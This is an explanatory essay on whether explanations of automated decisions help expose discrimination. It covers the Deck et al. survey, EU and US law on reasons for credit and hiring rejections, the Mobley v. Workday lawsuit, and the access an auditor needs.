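*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck et al., 2023) examined 175 papers and sorted their claims into seven kinds. Some papers claim that explanations promote fairness in general, and others that they help people measure unfairness, find its sources, reduce it, judge it, feel more fairly treated, or apply their own idea of fairness. The survey finds most of these claims too optimistic. There is better evidence that explanations can make people feel better informed, and that some kinds help people recognise unfairness in some settings. But people can also come to trust a system because of an explanation that contains no information, so a rise in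 trust doesn't show that the model has improved. People also tend to call an unfavourable decision unfair whatever the explanation.

Deck and colleagues also warn about laws that rely on a human reviewer as a safeguard. If the reviewer can't tell good recommendations from bad ones, the reviewer's approval only makes the model's decision look legitimate.

### What a European claimant can obtain

A court can hear evidence and demand more, so it doesn't have to spot discrimination at a glance. European law also eases the claimant's burden of proof. Once the claimant establishes facts from which the court can presume discrimination, the employer or lender must prove that there was none.

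The Court of Justice applied this idea to an opaque pay system in *Danfoss* (1989), where employees couldn't work out how their employer calculated individual pay. The court held that if a woman showed that women earned less than men on average, across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its system didn't discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected job applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, but that an employer's refusal to disclose anything can count towards a presumption of discrimination.

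Statistics help, but they may matter less in Europe than in the United States. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that EU non-discrimination law has relied less on statistical evidence and more on context and judges' intuition. A stated reason is therefore more valuable in Europe. Suppose the invented lender tells a group B applicant that their southern postcode led to the rejection. That reason, together with public figures on who lives in the south, might be enough for a presumption of indirect discrimination, and the lender would then have to justify its rule.

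The applicant may have a right to that reason under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complicated formula doesn't count as one. The court suggested it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

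This right covers only the customer's own case, so a lender with a higher income threshold for group B could answer truthfully without revealing the difference. The right also applies only to decisions that are essentially automated, so it probably wouldn't cover a system like the Austrian jobseeker model, where a court found that advisers made the real decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of that gap. It applies to decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit, even if a person makes the final decision. People seriously affected can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, until December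 2027 at the latest for these uses. The proposal didn't postpone Article 86 itself, but the right is of little use until the rules that define a high-risk system take effect.

The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, someone overseeing a hiring system would have to consider non-discrimination law, and wouldn't be bound by the vendor's chosen statistical measure of fairness. This job is demanding, and the people doing it may do no better than the participants in these experiments.

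### Reasons for refusing credit

For decades, American lenders have had to explain why they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a rejected applicant can obtain the specific principal reasons. The official commentary says that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. It also lets the lender name a factor without saying how or why it counted against them, so "length of residence" is enough.

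For scoring systems, the commentary accepts more than one way to choose the reasons. The lender can look for the features on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. These baselines can produce different letters. Suppose the invented lender's cut-off is 70, and an applicant has neither a steady income nor a northern postcode. People who only just pass have a steady income and a southern postcode. Compared with them, the applicant is 20 points short on income and level on postcode, so the letter mentions only income. Compared with all applicants, the same person is 11 points short on income and 5 points short on postcode, so the letter may mention both, even though postcode never affects a decision at this cut-off.

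Even a perfectly accurate letter seldom shows discrimination. With a cut-off of 80, the lender rejects 520 people in group A and 900 in group B. If it compares them with people who only just passed, it sends these letters:

| Reason in the letter | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 120 | 400 |
| Income | 320 | 100 |
| Income and postcode | 80 | 400 |

A group B applicant whose rejection letter cites postcode would find that a group A neighbour with the same income has an identical letter. To see the difference between the groups, someone must collect all the letters and know which group each applicant belongs to. The letters cite postcode in 89% of the rejections in group B and 38% of those in group A.

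If the loan is not for a home, the applicant may not be able to use that pattern, because the CFPB's April 2026 rule requires evidence that the lender deliberately used postcode as a stand-in for group. The table doesn't provide that evidence, since the letters would be the same if the northern bonus came from a factory closure. Internal emails, or tests showing that the lender knew of a fairer rule and rejected it, might help more.

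### *Mobley v. Workday*

Job applicants have no general federal right to reasons for a rejection, but they can still sue over disparate impact. President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority. That doesn't stop private claims under the main employment statute, because Congress wrote disparate impact into it in 1991. A claimant must normally identify the particular practice that causes the disparity, and an explanation could help them do so. If the parts of a decision process can't be separated, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. The employer can defend the practice as necessary for the job, but the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

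The leading test of these rules for AI is a case against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). He says one rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he had applied. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

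Mobley graduated from Morehouse, one of the historically Black colleges that Karvonen and Marks used to signal race in their tests of language models. Their results make it plausible that a system could infer his race from his résumé. But they did not test Workday's software, and some of the models they tested favoured candidates from Black colleges, so their results are not evidence of what Workday's software did.

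So far the court has mainly decided who can sue whom, and for what. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers if it screened applicants for them. She let the disparate impact claims continue but dismissed the intentional discrimination claim, because Mobley hadn't alleged facts showing that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. In June 2026 a judge again refused to dismiss claims against the company, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the claims in the case include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law. Workday had argued that the state's civil rights laws didn't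 apply. At a hearing, the judge called this argument "odd" because it seemed to expose a California company to the laws of every other state and country, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

None of these rulings finds that Workday's software discriminated. On a motion to dismiss, judges assume the claimant's factual allegations are true and ask whether the law would then provide a remedy. The court still has to decide whether the tools rejected older applicants more often, whether the age claimants are similar enough to continue as a group, and whether any disparity had a lawful justification. An appeal could end the age claim, because two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the age discrimination statute doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact.

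We can't tell from Mobley's own record whether he was discriminated against. If one applicant in fifty passes the first stage for jobs like these, and the outcomes are independent, someone who applies 100 times has a 13% chance of never passing, so thousands of people would have the same experience without any discrimination. If one in five passes, the chance is about one in five billion. Mobley doesn't know which figure is closer, but Workday and the employers can look it up. Even if the figure is one in five, the outcomes might not be independent, since every employer saw much the same résumé and may have used the same software. The résumé might also have lacked something that the jobs required.

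The evidence is therefore in the records of other applicants, which are stored on Workday's systems and belong to many employers. Workday told the court that its software had been involved in 1.1 billion rejections over the period in question. In July 2025 the judge ordered it to identify the customers that had switched on features from HiredScore, a recruitment tool Workday had bought. Identifying them matters because employers can use different features and settings, so an average over all employers could hide a tool that disadvantages older people at some firms, or make a rule that one employer added look like an effect of the software.

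### What an auditor would need

An auditor could start from the decision records, without any explanation of the model. Deck and colleagues report that some researchers consider explanations unnecessary for an audit when the regulator cares mainly about outcomes. But other questions require more access:

| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Do groups get different results? | Scores and decisions for everyone who applied, with their groups or good estimates of them |
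| Does a feature change the decision? | The version of the model that was in use, and permission to run altered applications |
| Why did the model learn to use it? | The target, the training data and records of how people made the earlier decisions |
| Do staff correct the model or make it worse? | The model's recommendation and the final decision in each case |
| Would a fairer model work as well? | Permission to retrain the model, and records of how past decisions turned out |

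A company's own explanations are a poor substitute. Deck and colleagues cite a proof by Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan that someone who receives a single explanation from a remote system can't tell whether it is a lie. They also cite an experiment by Jean-Marie John-Mathews showing that providers have an incentive to choose the kind of explanation least likely to reveal unfairness. Even without lying, a company with several equally accurate models can choose the one whose explanations look best.

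An auditor who is allowed to run the model depends less on the company's word, but *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that explanations built without access to a model's internals can't reliably certify it as fair. The auditor can prove that a feature matters in a particular case by running altered versions of the application, but usually needs to examine the model's internals to rule out that it ever relies on that feature.

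The hardest information to get is often which group each person belongs to. American lenders generally may not ask about race outside home lending, and employers seldom ask applicants their age, so auditors have to estimate race from names and addresses, or age from graduation dates. These estimates are least reliable for people whose names or careers are unusual for their group, and a model may treat those people differently from others in the group.
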